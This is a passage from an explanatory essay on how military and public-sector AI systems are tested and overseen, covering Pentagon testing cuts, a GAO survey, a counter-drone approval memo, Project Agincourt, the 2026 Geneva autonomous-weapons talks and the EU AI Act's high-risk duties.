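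Testing rules also depend on people to carry them out. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing cut by about half. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after release. The division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The ten projects come from a portfolio of more than 300 and some were at an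 early stage, so the survey cannot show how common these gaps are. Because it measured only procedures, it also cannot show how often the systems make errors.

The Pentagon has made approval of counter-drone weapons faster. Under a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and lawyers should generally finish their review within ten days. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must use existing approvals and test results from other parts of the government to speed up decisions. Reusing evidence is sensible where the conditions match, but a commander can learn little from a desert test about how a model distinguishes drones from birds on a wet coast. Nobody can know whether a retrained model creates new risk without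 testing it, so the usefulness of the exception for new risk depends heavily on whether officials treat every new version as a material change. The memo does not authorise anyone to compromise safety, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which carries the Pentagon's announcement. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a "corrected copy" on 10 November.

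A wider reorganisation, Project Agincourt, is due to create a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its leaders want competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat supplies the real sensors, weather and deception that laboratory tests lack. But a unit can count the vehicles it has destroyed more easily than the civilians it has misidentified, so combat results may favour a system that fires too readily. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal to give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. Such a command might test more often and under better conditions, but it would be judging the weapons it was created to field.

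### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

International talks have not yet produced a binding rule on testing. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have given themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, during which the expert group may recommend making it a binding protocol. The article notes that existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime.

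Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and that a single state can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. One advantage of consensus is that any protocol would have the agreement of states that build these weapons, though they would still be free not to join it.

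The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would prevent one class of error without any improvement in the models, because no such weapon could lawfully select a person. It would not affect a list of suspects that an officer approves. A ban on unpredictable weapons would require states to agree on how to show that a weapon is predictable, including the test conditions and the number of trials.

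### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes much more detailed duties, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to an army and to a police force, the Act can cover only the police version. The Act does not apply to British police forces because Britain has left the Union.

For high-risk systems, including many used for face recognition and welfare decisions, the Act requires the following:

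- Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and as free of errors as possible.
- The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
- The people who oversee a system must be able to override it and must be aware of automation bias. Two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, although the law can exempt the police.
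- Accuracy must be appropriate to the purpose and stay consistent throughout the system's life. Providers have to monitor the system after its release and assess it again after a substantial modification.

The Act does not set a limit on errors or a minimum number of trials for a test. Technical standards may supply some of these figures, but in many cases the provider will assess its own system.

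These duties were to apply to most listed uses from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. So nobody can yet compare error rates from before and after the duties apply.

Amsterdam's welfare model gives an early indication of how the Act's requirements may work, because the city voluntarily did much of what the Act will require. The model was still neither fair nor accurate, but the city discovered this through a monitored pilot and stopped as a result.
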